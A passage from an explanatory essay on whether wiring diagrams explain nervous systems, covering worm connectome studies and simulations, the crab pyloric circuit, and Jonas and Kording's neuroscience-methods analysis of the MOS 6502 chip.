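The wired and functional networks each have a group of hubs with many connections to one another, but only the left and right AVE neurons are in both groups. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's number of wired connections and its number of functional connections was 0.22 in the preprint.

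Dvali and colleagues also checked the familiar picture, drawn from the worm's wiring, in which signals run from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons. The synapses tend to run in that direction, but the measured signals showed no appreciable tendency to do so. Some sensory neurons in the head had more incoming functional connections than outgoing ones. The familiar picture may therefore describe the worm's wiring better than its signals.

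One weakness of these comparisons is that Randi and colleagues recorded some neurons much more often than others, and neurons with more recordings tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71). Dvali and colleagues argue that the uneven recording can't explain the hubs, which have far more connections than their number of recordings would predict. They would still like future experiments to sample the neurons more evenly.

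The signalling modules seem meaningful, because most of them contain a disproportionate share of one type of neuron, such as sensory neurons. But they differ from the modules someone would have drawn from the connectome.

### A model restricted to the real wiring

*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, 2024), a third study from Leifer's laboratory, presents a model that uses only the connections in the connectome and predicted the worm's responses well. This result seems at first to contradict the other two studies.

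The model is what mathematicians call a linear dynamical system. In its simplest form, it updates the activity of all the neurons at each moment like this:

next activity = W × current activity + effect of the stimulus + random noise

W is a table with one row and one column for each neuron, and each entry gives the strength and sign of one neuron's influence on another. Creamer and colleagues set an entry to zero wherever the connectome has no synapse and fitted the other entries to part of Randi's recordings. Then they stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the results with recordings from worms they had not used for fitting.

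Even a perfect model could not predict every response correctly, because the same stimulus has different effects in different worms and on different occasions. Creamer and colleagues therefore compared their model's accuracy with the reproducibility of the responses. The model's accuracy was 92 per cent of that reproducibility. As a hypothetical example, if the responses of one group of worms had a correlation of 0.50 with those of another group, the model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.46 with the measured responses.

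Models with a shuffled connectome, which had the same number of connections but in the wrong places, did much worse. This is the best evidence that the real wiring matters, because the shuffled models had just as many free parameters. Adding connections that don't exist in the worm didn't improve the model, and The Transmitter reports that a model with no restriction on its wiring performed poorly.

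Dvali's findings are consistent with this. A functional connection combines the effects of every route between two neurons, so a map of functional connections will differ from a map of wires even if every signal travels by wire. Creamer's model passes signals through several intermediate neurons to correctly predict responses between neurons that have no direct connection.

Randi's findings are compatible too. Their first simulation used signs and strengths estimated from anatomy and genes, and it failed. Creamer and colleagues learned these values from recordings of living worms, so their success doesn't show that the connectome alone is enough to predict the responses. Randi and colleagues also tried fitting the signs and strengths, but still got a poor match. They made simplifying assumptions when fitting, and they measured the result against perfect agreement, whereas Creamer and colleagues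 measured theirs against what the variation between worms allows. Those differences probably account for much of the gap.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, presented by Manuel Beiran, examines when a network's wiring and recordings from a few of its neurons are enough to infer the activity of the rest. The inference works well above chance, and the number of recordings it needs depends on the complexity of the overall activity pattern rather than the number of neurons. Without the wiring, the same recordings are not enough. A connectome may therefore be much more useful with recordings than alone.

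The role of the peptides is less clear. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", which fits the finding that extra connections didn't help. Matthew Creamer added that extrasynaptic signalling may still be very important for particular connections, and that differences between worms could be hiding some of it. The fit could also conceal peptide signals. If RID excites URX through a peptide, a model that has only wires can reproduce the effect by strengthening a wired route between them, and will then predict the signals correctly through the wrong mechanism.

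Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved in the work, raised a broader form of this concern. He thinks the model could be a significant advance because it gives evidence that the wiring causes the pattern of signals. But he said only the model "knows where that causality is coming from". He suggested testing it on a part of the connectome that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system. If the fitted model sends a signal through a particular interneuron there, experimenters could kill that neuron and see whether the response disappears, as Chalfie did for touch.

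The model predicts the effects of one kind of intervention well in worms it was not fitted to. It doesn't yet provide a short explanation, because fitting it produces a large table of connection strengths.

### Simulated worms

People have been trying to simulate the worm's nervous system since well before these measurements existed. A 2025 article in Asterisk magazine, by a researcher working on such a simulation, sets a sensible standard. A simulated worm on a simulated plate should behave as a real worm does on a real plate. It should react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and its behavior should not drift further from the real worm's over time. No simulation has met this standard.

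Early simulations of the worm lacked data on how its neurons behave. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement, and their virtual worm responded to pokes on the head. But the group didn't know the electrical properties of the connections, so they built in the right response by having a machine-learning program search for values that would produce it.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began after a 2010 New Year's resolution on Twitter, aimed to build a complete and realistic simulated worm that anyone could download and modify. Its *Master Reference List* includes papers on c302, a framework for modelling the nervous system, and on ways of testing simulations against biological data. According to an article in Asterisk, the project has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, because of a lack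 of data. For a long time, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, which is feasible for about three neurons at once.

Later simulations do produce lifelike movement. In Shlizerman and Kim's *Dynamic Worm* (2019), a model of 279 neurons drives simulated muscles and a body, and forces on the body feed back into the neurons. Injecting current into particular neurons produces typical worm movements. BAAIWorm (Zhao et al., 2024) also connects a simulated brain to a body and an environment, and its worm zigzags towards a target much as real worms do.

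A narrower model may be more informative. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, models the small group of neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement. An earlier version, *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025), explains that the connections come from the connectome and that the physiological values were inferred from recordings of the whole brain and of single neurons. Given realistic input from over a hundred other neurons, the model switches between forward and reverse at seemingly random times, and its statistics closely resemble those of real recordings.

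Sar and colleagues simulated the whole network outside the pharynx to study how the known behavioural circuits relate to the flow of signals. The neurons for crawling forwards and those for crawling backwards mostly fell into separate groups whose members respond together, while the sensory circuits were spread over several groups. The main results held up when they replaced the conventional signs with signs inferred from genes. These findings come from a simulation, whose accuracy depends on how well its equations describe the worm's neurons.

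Lifelike movement is a poor test of a simulation. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulated worm brain to a simulated fruit fly body. Following BAAIWorm, they set the strength of each connection between the worm's 302 neurons from synapse counts and its sign from the sending neuron's transmitter. They fed readings from 148 sensors on the fly's legs and body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs.

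The result walked like a real fly. Brunton and colleagues call it "scientifically meaningless" because worms have no legs, and the fly's legs alone need more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the network between the motor neurons and the legs. They argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain without loss.

Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, tested something close to that claim. Nichele used worm connectomes as fixed networks, trained only a small output stage to perform various tasks, and then did the same with randomised networks of equal size. The randomised networks often did better. This doesn't conflict with Creamer's finding that shuffled models did much worse, because those models had to predict the signals of actual worms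 rather than perform a general task. Nichele's result does suggest that anyone who claims a simulation works because of its connectome could test the claim by shuffling the connections, retraining the simulation, and seeing whether it gets worse.

### Proposals to record and stimulate every neuron

If data on living neurons is what's missing, one could try to collect all of it, as David Dalrymple planned to do at MIT. His project, Nemaload, was to use light to disturb a worm's neurons many thousands of times and record what happened. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, when the tools were not ready.

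Gal Haspel, Edward Boyden and other neuroscientists have since argued for a much larger effort of the same kind. They want to record and stimulate every neuron in the worm, in many combinations and during many behaviours, until they can describe how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. The worm suits this better than any other animal because it is transparent and because every individual has the same neurons, so researchers can pool their data. Wiring differs between individuals, which makes pooling less exact and is one reason the Asterisk article calls for recordings from thousands of worms.

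Researchers have combined recordings from about 900 worms, covering some 250 identified neurons, into a public dataset for training models. Boyden and Yang (2024) report that each doubling of the training data cuts artificial neural networks' error in predicting the worm's neural activity by a similar amount. However, the networks only had to predict the next moment. A simulation that runs for minutes has to build on its own predictions, so small errors can accumulate.

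Randi's experiment stimulated one neuron at a time, so it can't show what happens when two signals arrive together. This matters if neurons do more than add up their inputs. The head has 188 neurons, which gives 17,578 possible pairs to stimulate. At one stimulus every 30 seconds for 40 minutes per worm, testing each pair once would take about 220 worms, and testing every group of three would take more than 13,000. Responses vary so much that each test would need to be repeated, which would take even more worms.

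*Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial. A functional map averaged over many worms or trials therefore can't show how a worm's neurons change its behaviour over seconds or minutes.

In September 2026, Sar and colleagues still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved. A complete simulation would be far easier to experiment on than the worm. Researchers could, for example, remove the peptides or give every synapse the same strength, and find out which details the worm's behaviour depends on. But the simulation could be as hard to explain as the worm, so it would not immediately resolve the relationship.

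## How one crab circuit produces many rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have long known more about how its neurons affect one another than they have about the roundworm's. They mapped the ganglion by putting electrodes into its cells and recording the cells' effects on one another, so they knew whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory as well as which neurons were connected. The ganglion also has only about a tenth as many neurons as the worm. If a wiring diagram alone can explain what a nervous system does, it should be able to explain what this ganglion does.

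The ganglion has 25 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, according to the review *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*. They produce two main rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm controls chewing inside the stomach, and the pyloric rhythm controls the pumping and filtering of the chewed food. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, the pyloric rhythm runs all the time and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm takes 6 to 10 seconds per cycle, and experimenters can start it by stimulating neurons outside the ganglion, as *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* describes. The circuits keep working in salt water after experimenters remove them from the animal, which makes them unusually easy to study.

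### From pacemaker to rebound

The core of the pyloric circuit has four types of neuron, called AB, PD, LP and PY. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has studied them for decades and summarised how they work in *Variability, Homeostasis and Compensation in Rhythmic Motor Networks*, a keynote lecture to network scientists. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. AB fires a burst of signals without any prompting, because of the ion channels in its membrane (pores that let electric current in and out). Gap junctions join AB to two PD neurons, which burst along with it and widen the stomach's pyloric region.
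2. While AB and PD fire, they inhibit LP and PY, which fall silent.
3. When the burst ends, the inhibition fades and LP and PY rebound, firing bursts of their own that narrow the stomach. LP recovers first and PY follows.
4. AB starts its next burst and silences them again.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) report average timings from 99 lobsters. A cycle lasts 1.5 seconds. LP starts 0.8 seconds after PD, and PY starts 0.3 seconds after LP. LP recovers sooner than PY partly because most of its inhibition comes from AB, whose synapses act and fade quickly. PY gets more of its inhibition from PD, whose synapses are slower. LP and PY also have different ion channels.

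All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so someone with only the diagram might expect it to do nothing. The diagram doesn't show that AB bursts by itself or that LP and PY fire on rebound from inhibition. Marder told the network scientists, "None of you could a priori predict what this circuit would do." She added that it had taken a long time to reach even a first approximation of the answer.

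### One diagram, several rhythms

Neuromodulators can change every neuron and every synapse in the ganglion. Dopamine, for example, alters several kinds of ion channel, the strength of synapses, and the part of the nerve fibre where signals start, according to the review *Dopamine*. Some modulators make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Others strengthen an existing synapse that had no effect before. Many reach the ganglion through the blood or by diffusion, so the wiring diagram doesn't show them, just as the worm's diagram doesn't show its peptides.

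Modulators can also change which rhythms a neuron takes part in. A neuron called LPG normally fires only in the pyloric rhythm, because gap junctions tie it to the pacemaker. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) reports that LPG fired in both rhythms when experimenters bathed the ganglion in the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide. It alternated between long, slow bursts in time with the chewing and short, fast bursts in time with the pumping.

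The experimenters also had to silence LP, because the bath excites it. In the animal, the neuron that supplies the peptide also inhibits LP, so it produces the same chewing rhythm without any change to the wiring. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the diagram into "pyloric neurons" and "gastric neurons", although researchers often do so for convenience.

Modulators can also make circuits behave more alike. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024), experimenters applied several modulators together at moderate concentrations, and the pyloric rhythms of different animals became more similar. A ganglion without its usual modulators may therefore be a misleading guide to how the circuit behaves in the animal.

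### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz and colleagues studied how precisely an animal must set the properties of its neurons and synapses to produce a normal pyloric rhythm. According to Marder, most experimenters would once have guessed that each property had to be within about 5 per cent of its correct value.

Prinz and colleagues simplified the circuit to three model neurons: a pacemaker representing AB and the PDs together, one neuron for LP, and one for all the PYs. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different amounts of eight types of ion channel. Seven synapses joined the three neurons. Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (a measure of how easily current flows), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. That gives 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of neurons and 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations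 of synapse strengths, or 20,250,000 circuits. They simulated all of them, which took several months on a computer cluster.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 timing measures within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The strictest requirement was that each measure fall within two standard deviations of the average for the 99 lobsters. Cycle length, for instance, had to be between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

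All 150 combinations of neurons could meet this requirement with suitable synapses. The table below compares two of them and shows only some of the channels that differ. The numbers are maximum conductances (in millisiemens per square centimetre), which indicate how much current a channel type can carry.

| Neuron and channel | Combination A | Combination B |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, sodium | 100 | 300 |
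| Pacemaker, slow calcium | 6 | 2 |
| Pacemaker, transient potassium | 50 | 10 |
| LP, slow calcium | 4 | 10 |
| LP, delayed potassium | 25 | 100 |
| PY, sodium | 100 | 500 |
| PY, leak | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Different settings can also produce almost the same rhythm. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with very similar bursts, although every conductance they plot for the pair differs at least threefold. They also searched for circuits within 10 per cent of a fast, a medium and a slow target rhythm on all 15 measures, and found 534, 633 and 207 respectively. In each group, the strength of most synapses still ranged from zero to the maximum.

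A few settings did matter individually. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits that met the strictest requirement, and it is weak in real animals too. The choice of pacemaker largely determined the speed of the rhythm.

The same simulations show how little of a circuit's behaviour can be predicted from its diagram. All 20 million circuits came from one diagram, though some had synapses set to zero, and nearly 98 per cent of them failed to produce a lobster's rhythm. Prinz and colleagues give five examples that have identical synapse strengths and differ only in their neurons. In one, LP fires steadily while the other neurons stay silent. Another bursts irregularly, a third skips every other PY burst, and a fourth has LP and PY in the wrong order. Only the fifth resembles the pyloric rhythm.

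### Different settings or different mechanisms?

The 452,516 successful circuits don't necessarily represent that many different mechanisms, because they all share a broad sequence from pacemaker to inhibition to rebound. Prinz and colleagues built this sequence in by choosing pacemakers that burst by themselves and follower neurons that rebound after inhibition, with LP quicker than PY. The circuits varied in how their channels and synapses carried out the sequence, which in Marr's terms is closer to the level of implementation than to the algorithm.

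A smaller simulation gives better evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, describes a model of five neurons in which two pairs produce a fast and a slow rhythm, and a fifth neuron can join either. Weakening the gap junctions makes the fifth neuron switch rhythms, and so does weakening either the synapses onto it or the synapses within the two pairs. The results are almost identical, so an experimenter who saw only the switch could not tell which change had caused it. Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour in artificial networks.

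In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich challenged the conclusion that real animals vary as much as the simulated circuits do. They also questioned whether a database of simulations is a suitable way to find out, since such a database can show that many settings would work, but not which of them animals use.

Measurements of real neurons give some support to Prinz and colleagues. They cite experiments in which the same channel in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. Lobster growth also supports them. A lobster's neurons get much bigger as it matures, so their channels and synapses have to change, yet Marder reports that juvenile and adult rhythms look virtually identical.

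The variability also appears outside the 2004 model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) used another set of model circuits. These all had similar timing, but 7 of their 15 parameters each varied across more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

### Tuning and temperature

Each setting can vary widely, but which values work depends on the other settings. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a search for settings that would reproduce a recording from a real crab. The model had 31 settings: eight channel conductances for each of three neurons, plus seven synapse strengths. The search found two very different sets of values that both matched the recording, and a continuous path of working sets between them. Small steps off the path in some directions quickly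 destroyed the rhythm. When the researchers drew each value separately from its own workable range, the resulting circuits rarely worked.

This is a problem for anyone who combines measurements of different properties from different animals. Even if each value is realistic, the combination may describe an animal that couldn't digest its food. The proposals to pool recordings from thousands of roundworms face a similar risk if worms also compensate for one unusual property with another.

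Temperature tests the tuning further, because heat speeds up some processes in a neuron more than others. Over a range of 15°C, the crab's pyloric rhythm becomes two to three times faster, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and at the same relative points in the cycle. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* shows that a model circuit can do the same. Besides the 31 conductances, the modellers had to choose 24 numbers for how strongly different processes respond to heat. Random guessing would almost never have found a combination that worked, so they used an optimisation program, starting from 36 different circuits that worked at 10°C.

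*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) compared the effects of disturbing the synapses and disturbing the neurons' own channels in 100 model circuits, which had different parameters but similar rhythms. The rhythms survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the channels. If real circuits are similar, even a perfect measurement of every synapse would leave out the properties the rhythm is most sensitive to.

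### Necessary but not sufficient

Marder and the worm researcher Bargmann argued in 2013 that a connectome is necessary but must be combined with recordings, experimental manipulation and models. They gave three reasons why the diagram isn't enough: modulators change the circuit, neurons have their own dynamics, and signals can usually take several routes between the same two cells. Marder's view is more moderate than the one suggested by the host of the podcast Brain Inspired, who asked her in an interview what hope there is for networks of millions of neurons if it is nearly impossible to infer how 30 produce their output.

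They supported this with synapse counts from the worm's touch circuit. The PLM sensors in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but PVC, the only class essential to the escape, receives only 4 of them. At the head, the essential link is 2 synapses out of 58. Someone who ranked the routes by synapse count would have picked the wrong ones, even in this circuit, which is the connectome's best-known success.

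But the crab circuit is among the best understood in neuroscience, largely because its wiring is known. In the early 1980s, Marder and Judith Eisen realised that nine different circuits joining AB, PD and LP would all fit their recordings. They identified the right one by killing individual neurons and pairs of neurons with light. LP had appeared to inhibit AB directly, but it actually inhibits PD, and the effect reaches AB through the gap junctions. Without that result, they would have misunderstood how LP influences the pacemaker. Marder calls a connectivity diagram "absolutely necessary" for understanding how a circuit behaves over time, though only a starting point.

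According to Scientific American, many in the field use the slogan "A connectome is necessary, but not sufficient." The crab circuit supports both parts of the slogan, though its diagram came from electrical recordings. An anatomical map of the same 30 neurons would have been less informative.

With the diagram and decades of recordings, researchers can do more with this circuit than with the whole worm. They can predict the order of the bursts and the effects of many interventions, though they predict those effects less reliably in a particular animal whose settings they haven't measured. Their simulations produce rhythms within the natural range, but so many different simulations do this that researchers can't infer much about any one lobster's channels from a match. Experimenters have also made two living neurons from the ganglion fire in alternation by connecting them through synapses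 simulated on a computer.

The circuit does best on the explanation test. The four steps from pacemaker to rebound are much shorter than a list of 31 parameters, and they apply to animals whose parameters differ severalfold. A complete list of one lobster's parameters would be more exact, but it might not fit another lobster.

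## A microprocessor studied with neuroscience methods and read by engineers

Researchers who analyse the crab's 30 neurons have no complete and correct account of the circuit to check their results against. Jonas writes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists therefore need the right data to tell whether an analysis method works, but need working methods to tell whether the data will be useful. Jonas and Kording tried to get around this problem by applying neuroscience's methods to a computer chip. Engineers can explain the chip at every level from its transistors to its software, so researchers can check the results against a ground truth, a correct account known independently of those methods.

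The chip was the MOS 6502, which came out in 1975. It ran the Apple I, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version.

### From photographs to a simulated chip

The netlist came from Visual6502, a project by Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman. The original paper designs are gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, so the three recovered the circuit from the chips. They dissolved the casing in acid and photographed the surface through a microscope. Then they stripped off the upper layers and photographed the silicon underneath, as NESdev Wiki's *Photos of MOS 6502D* describes. They aligned the two images and drew the outlines of the chip's physical components. There were about 20,000 components, according to the project's account quoted in *Visual 6502 Processor Simulation* (2010). The team could derive the netlist from the outlines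 because the way these shapes touch and overlap determines the circuit.

Besides the 3,510 transistors in the netlist, the chip has others that pull a wire up to high voltage when nothing else pulls it down. The team couldn't photograph the layer that would have identified them, so they inferred 1,018 of these transistors from the rest of the circuit. Even this "full connectome" therefore depends partly on the team's knowledge of how such circuits work.

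The resulting simulator calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording used a fast version that ran about 1,000 clock cycles a second, roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each.

Jonas and Kording also described in advance what a satisfying explanation would look like. The chip repeats one cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include the registers, which each store one 8-bit number, and the arithmetic logic unit, which can add the contents of two registers. The chip stores the result in a register or in memory and fetches the next instruction. Most computer science undergraduates learn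 this explanation, which includes almost nothing about individual transistors. They judged each method by how much it helped them reach this explanation.

### Sorting and disabling the transistors

Only one of the methods, an algorithm that Jonas and Kording had developed for connectomes, examined the wiring itself. It sorts parts into types by what they connect to and how far apart they are. On the area around three of the registers, it separated transistors that store a bit from transistors that mostly act as inverters (turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1). Another group controls the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, though in a brain these groups might be mistaken for cell types.

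This was arguably the most useful result, since the groups do correspond to different jobs. But the algorithm only formed the groups, and people who already knew the chip described what each one does.

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
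|---|---|
| Every game still starts | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two of the three games fail | 200 |
| One of the three games fails | 186 |

(The four figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

Removing a transistor in the last row may stop *Donkey Kong* while the other games start normally, but no part of the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*, which is a program stored outside it. The transistor belongs to something general, such as an adder. Presumably one game needs that operation while starting up, or applies it to numbers for which the fault matters, and the other two don't. Calling the transistor a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be the same mistake as calling gate 3 of the five-gate adder the "0 + 1 gate". Jonas and Kording expect that the results would not carry over to other games.

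The lesions established causes, since each of the 1,560 transistors in the second row is necessary for starting all three games. But Chalfie learned much more from killing neurons in the worm because he was testing a single reflex and had already predicted from the wiring what each loss would do.

### Recording the transistors

The remaining methods used recordings of the chip's activity. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", the equivalent of a neuron firing.

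Neuroscientists often ask what a neuron is tuned to, for instance by plotting how often it fires against the brightness of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, with curves like those of real neurons. None of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Their activity probably varied with brightness because both changed as the game went through different stages.

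They then looked at which of 64 transistors fired together at each moment. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but the transistors did not act independently. When the researchers shuffled the data to make them independent, the number firing together no longer matched the chip's. Physiologists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong overall coordination in groups of neurons, and they often assume that it can reveal how neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce it through very simple interactions, so researchers can infer little about the mechanism from the pattern.

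Brain scanners and some electrodes measure the average activity of many neurons in a region. When Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching within regions of the chip, each region had its own rhythms. These rhythms were weaker at higher frequencies, roughly as they are in brain recordings, although Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks. Some neuroscientists take this pattern as a sign that the brain organises itself into a state between order and disorder. It is hard to believe that a processor does the same, because its rhythms are a by-product of its computation.

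To find out which regions influence which, they used Granger causality, a method that compares two ways of predicting a signal Y:

- from the past values of Y alone
- from the past values of Y and of another signal, X

If including X improves the predictions of Y, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. X can Granger-cause Y without actually causing it, because something unrecorded may drive both. Jonas and Kording applied a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions, and compared its results with the known design. In the table, the accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic, and the status bits record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero.

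| Result | What the chip really does |
|---|---|
| The registers affect the accumulator | Correct |
| The decoder affects the status bits | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder communicate (*Donkey Kong*) | Wrong, they work independently |
| The accumulator doesn't affect the registers (*Pitfall*) | Wrong, it does |

Someone who didn't know the chip would have had no way to tell the correct results from the wrong ones.

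The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. Neuroscientists often suspect that the activity of thousands of neurons reflects a few underlying signals. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for such signals by approximating a large table of activity as the product of two small ones:

activity ≈ W × H

Here the activity table has a row for each transistor and a column for each of 100,000 moments. H contains six signals that vary over time, and W gives the amount of each signal in each transistor's activity. No entry in W or H can be negative. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results.

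Jonas and Kording compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One matched the chip's clock, another matched the same clock half a cycle later, and a third matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. All of these matter to the chip, but knowing that it has a clock and uses memory is far from knowing how it computes. Finding the matches also required a list of known signals, which nobody has for a brain. The factorisation approximates 351 million numbers with about 620,000, but compressing the data doesn't explain it.

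### Objections and replies

Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT in 2015. He told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that some people in the audience said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed something that "most thoughtful people believe but haven't said out loud".

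The chip only started the games and nobody played them, which is one obvious weakness of the study. Jonas and Kording answer that the simulator was too slow for play and that nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. They add that a joystick and a few switches would have given only a narrow set of inputs anyway, much like the reaching tasks in many studies of movement. They accept that the recordings missed much of what the chip can do, which particularly affects the factorisation.

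They also concede that no experiment isolated a single operation. If the chip had only added, over and over, the lesions could have identified the adder. The researchers could have written a program that did this, but chose not to because biologists can't make an animal perform one mental operation and nothing else. This makes the comparison with brain research fairer, but the experiment therefore didn't show how much lesions could reveal with a better choice of task.

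Another complaint is that better methods exist. Jonas and Kording describe theirs as the classic ones that graduate students learn, and acknowledge that newer ones may reveal more. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, criticizes them for never stimulating small groups of parts directly. An experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor and soon learn that it is a switch. Doing the same to a handful of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and setting the inputs of a slightly larger circuit would reveal an adder. Using the netlist to see how the modules fit together, the experimenter might arrive at a description that would satisfy an engineer.

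This is a good objection, because the simulation allows any manipulation, and the recipe would be harder to follow in an animal. When Leifer's laboratory stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, the signals spread through the rest of the network, whereas in a simulated chip, a researcher can cut out a small circuit and control every input. Benster also doubts that the last steps would work on a brain, since nobody knows whether it has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's.

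The most common objection is that a brain is not a processor. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections whenever they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* even raises the possibility that the brain isn't a computer in any sense.

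Jonas and Kording agree that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they see little reason to think the methods would work better on a brain, because most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It is small, it always does the same thing in the same situation, and experimenters can access every part. Spare circuits in a brain, for example, would make lesions harder to interpret, since an important region might seem useless if another took over its work.

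This reply doesn't fully answer Sejnowski's point that a processor's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* differ in their programs, so nobody could have found what distinguishes them by studying the chip's transistors. An animal's skills depend on its own neurons and synapses, so a lesion that affects only one behaviour might be more informative in a brain. Sejnowski's point makes the *Donkey Kong* transistor a weaker warning about lesion studies, but it doesn't defend the tuning curves or the Granger results, which were wrong about the chip's own workings.

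### Testing the methods on artificial networks

Lindsay accepts that neuroscientists should test their tools on systems they can fully observe and manipulate, but prefers artificial neural networks to a microprocessor. These networks resemble brains more closely than a chip does, and some predict the activity of real neurons in the visual system, so a tool's failure on such a network would be harder to dismiss.

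Unlike Jonas and Kording, Lindsay thinks it is an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. They may also come to favour methods that find only the tidy sort of mechanism that a person would design. Without a known answer to compare with, Lindsay relies on further experiments and grades each method by how far it gets:

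1. Its results are null or impossible to interpret.
2. Its results give some intuition but don't suggest what to do next.
3. Its results suggest a specific new experiment.
4. Someone performs that experiment and it confirms the idea.

Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis reaches the third grade if it separates the network's activity into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect the noise. If researchers then delete the noise patterns and the network recognises digits better, the analysis reaches the fourth. By this standard, the chip's tuning curves would reach only the third grade. They suggest that disabling the tuned transistors should disturb the picture's brightness in some specific way, but an experiment would probably have refuted this.

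Studies of artificial networks had already cast doubt on tuning as a guide to a unit's importance. Lindsay cites several in which sharply tuned units mattered less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and sometimes strong tuning went with worse performance. Methods that depend on rhythms or random variation are harder to test this way, because most artificial networks have neither and experimenters would have to add them first.

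A drawback of the proposal is that when every method fails on a network, researchers can't be sure there was anything simple to find. They can be sure with the chip, because engineers have the simple explanation, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

### How engineers read a netlist

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. Engineers use quite different ones. Beregnyei Balázs, for instance, drew a schematic of a 6502 from a photograph of the chip and wrote notes explaining its circuits, according to NESdev Wiki's *Balazs' schematic and documents*. NESdev Wiki's *MOS 6502* lists the Visual6502 project's write-ups on the timing of data moving through the chip and on instruction codes that the manufacturer doesn't support, including a detailed explanation of how one of them, XAA, behaves.

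Security researchers have turned this kind of work into a field called hardware reverse engineering. They want to know, for instance, whether a factory has added a hidden circuit that leaks secret keys. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers in the field. The table shows the main steps from a list of transistors to an explanation, and the knowledge engineers bring to each step. A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit until the next tick of the clock.

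| Step | What engineers look for | What they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors to gates | Small arrangements of transistors that recur across the chip | How a transistor switches, and which arrangements form which gates |
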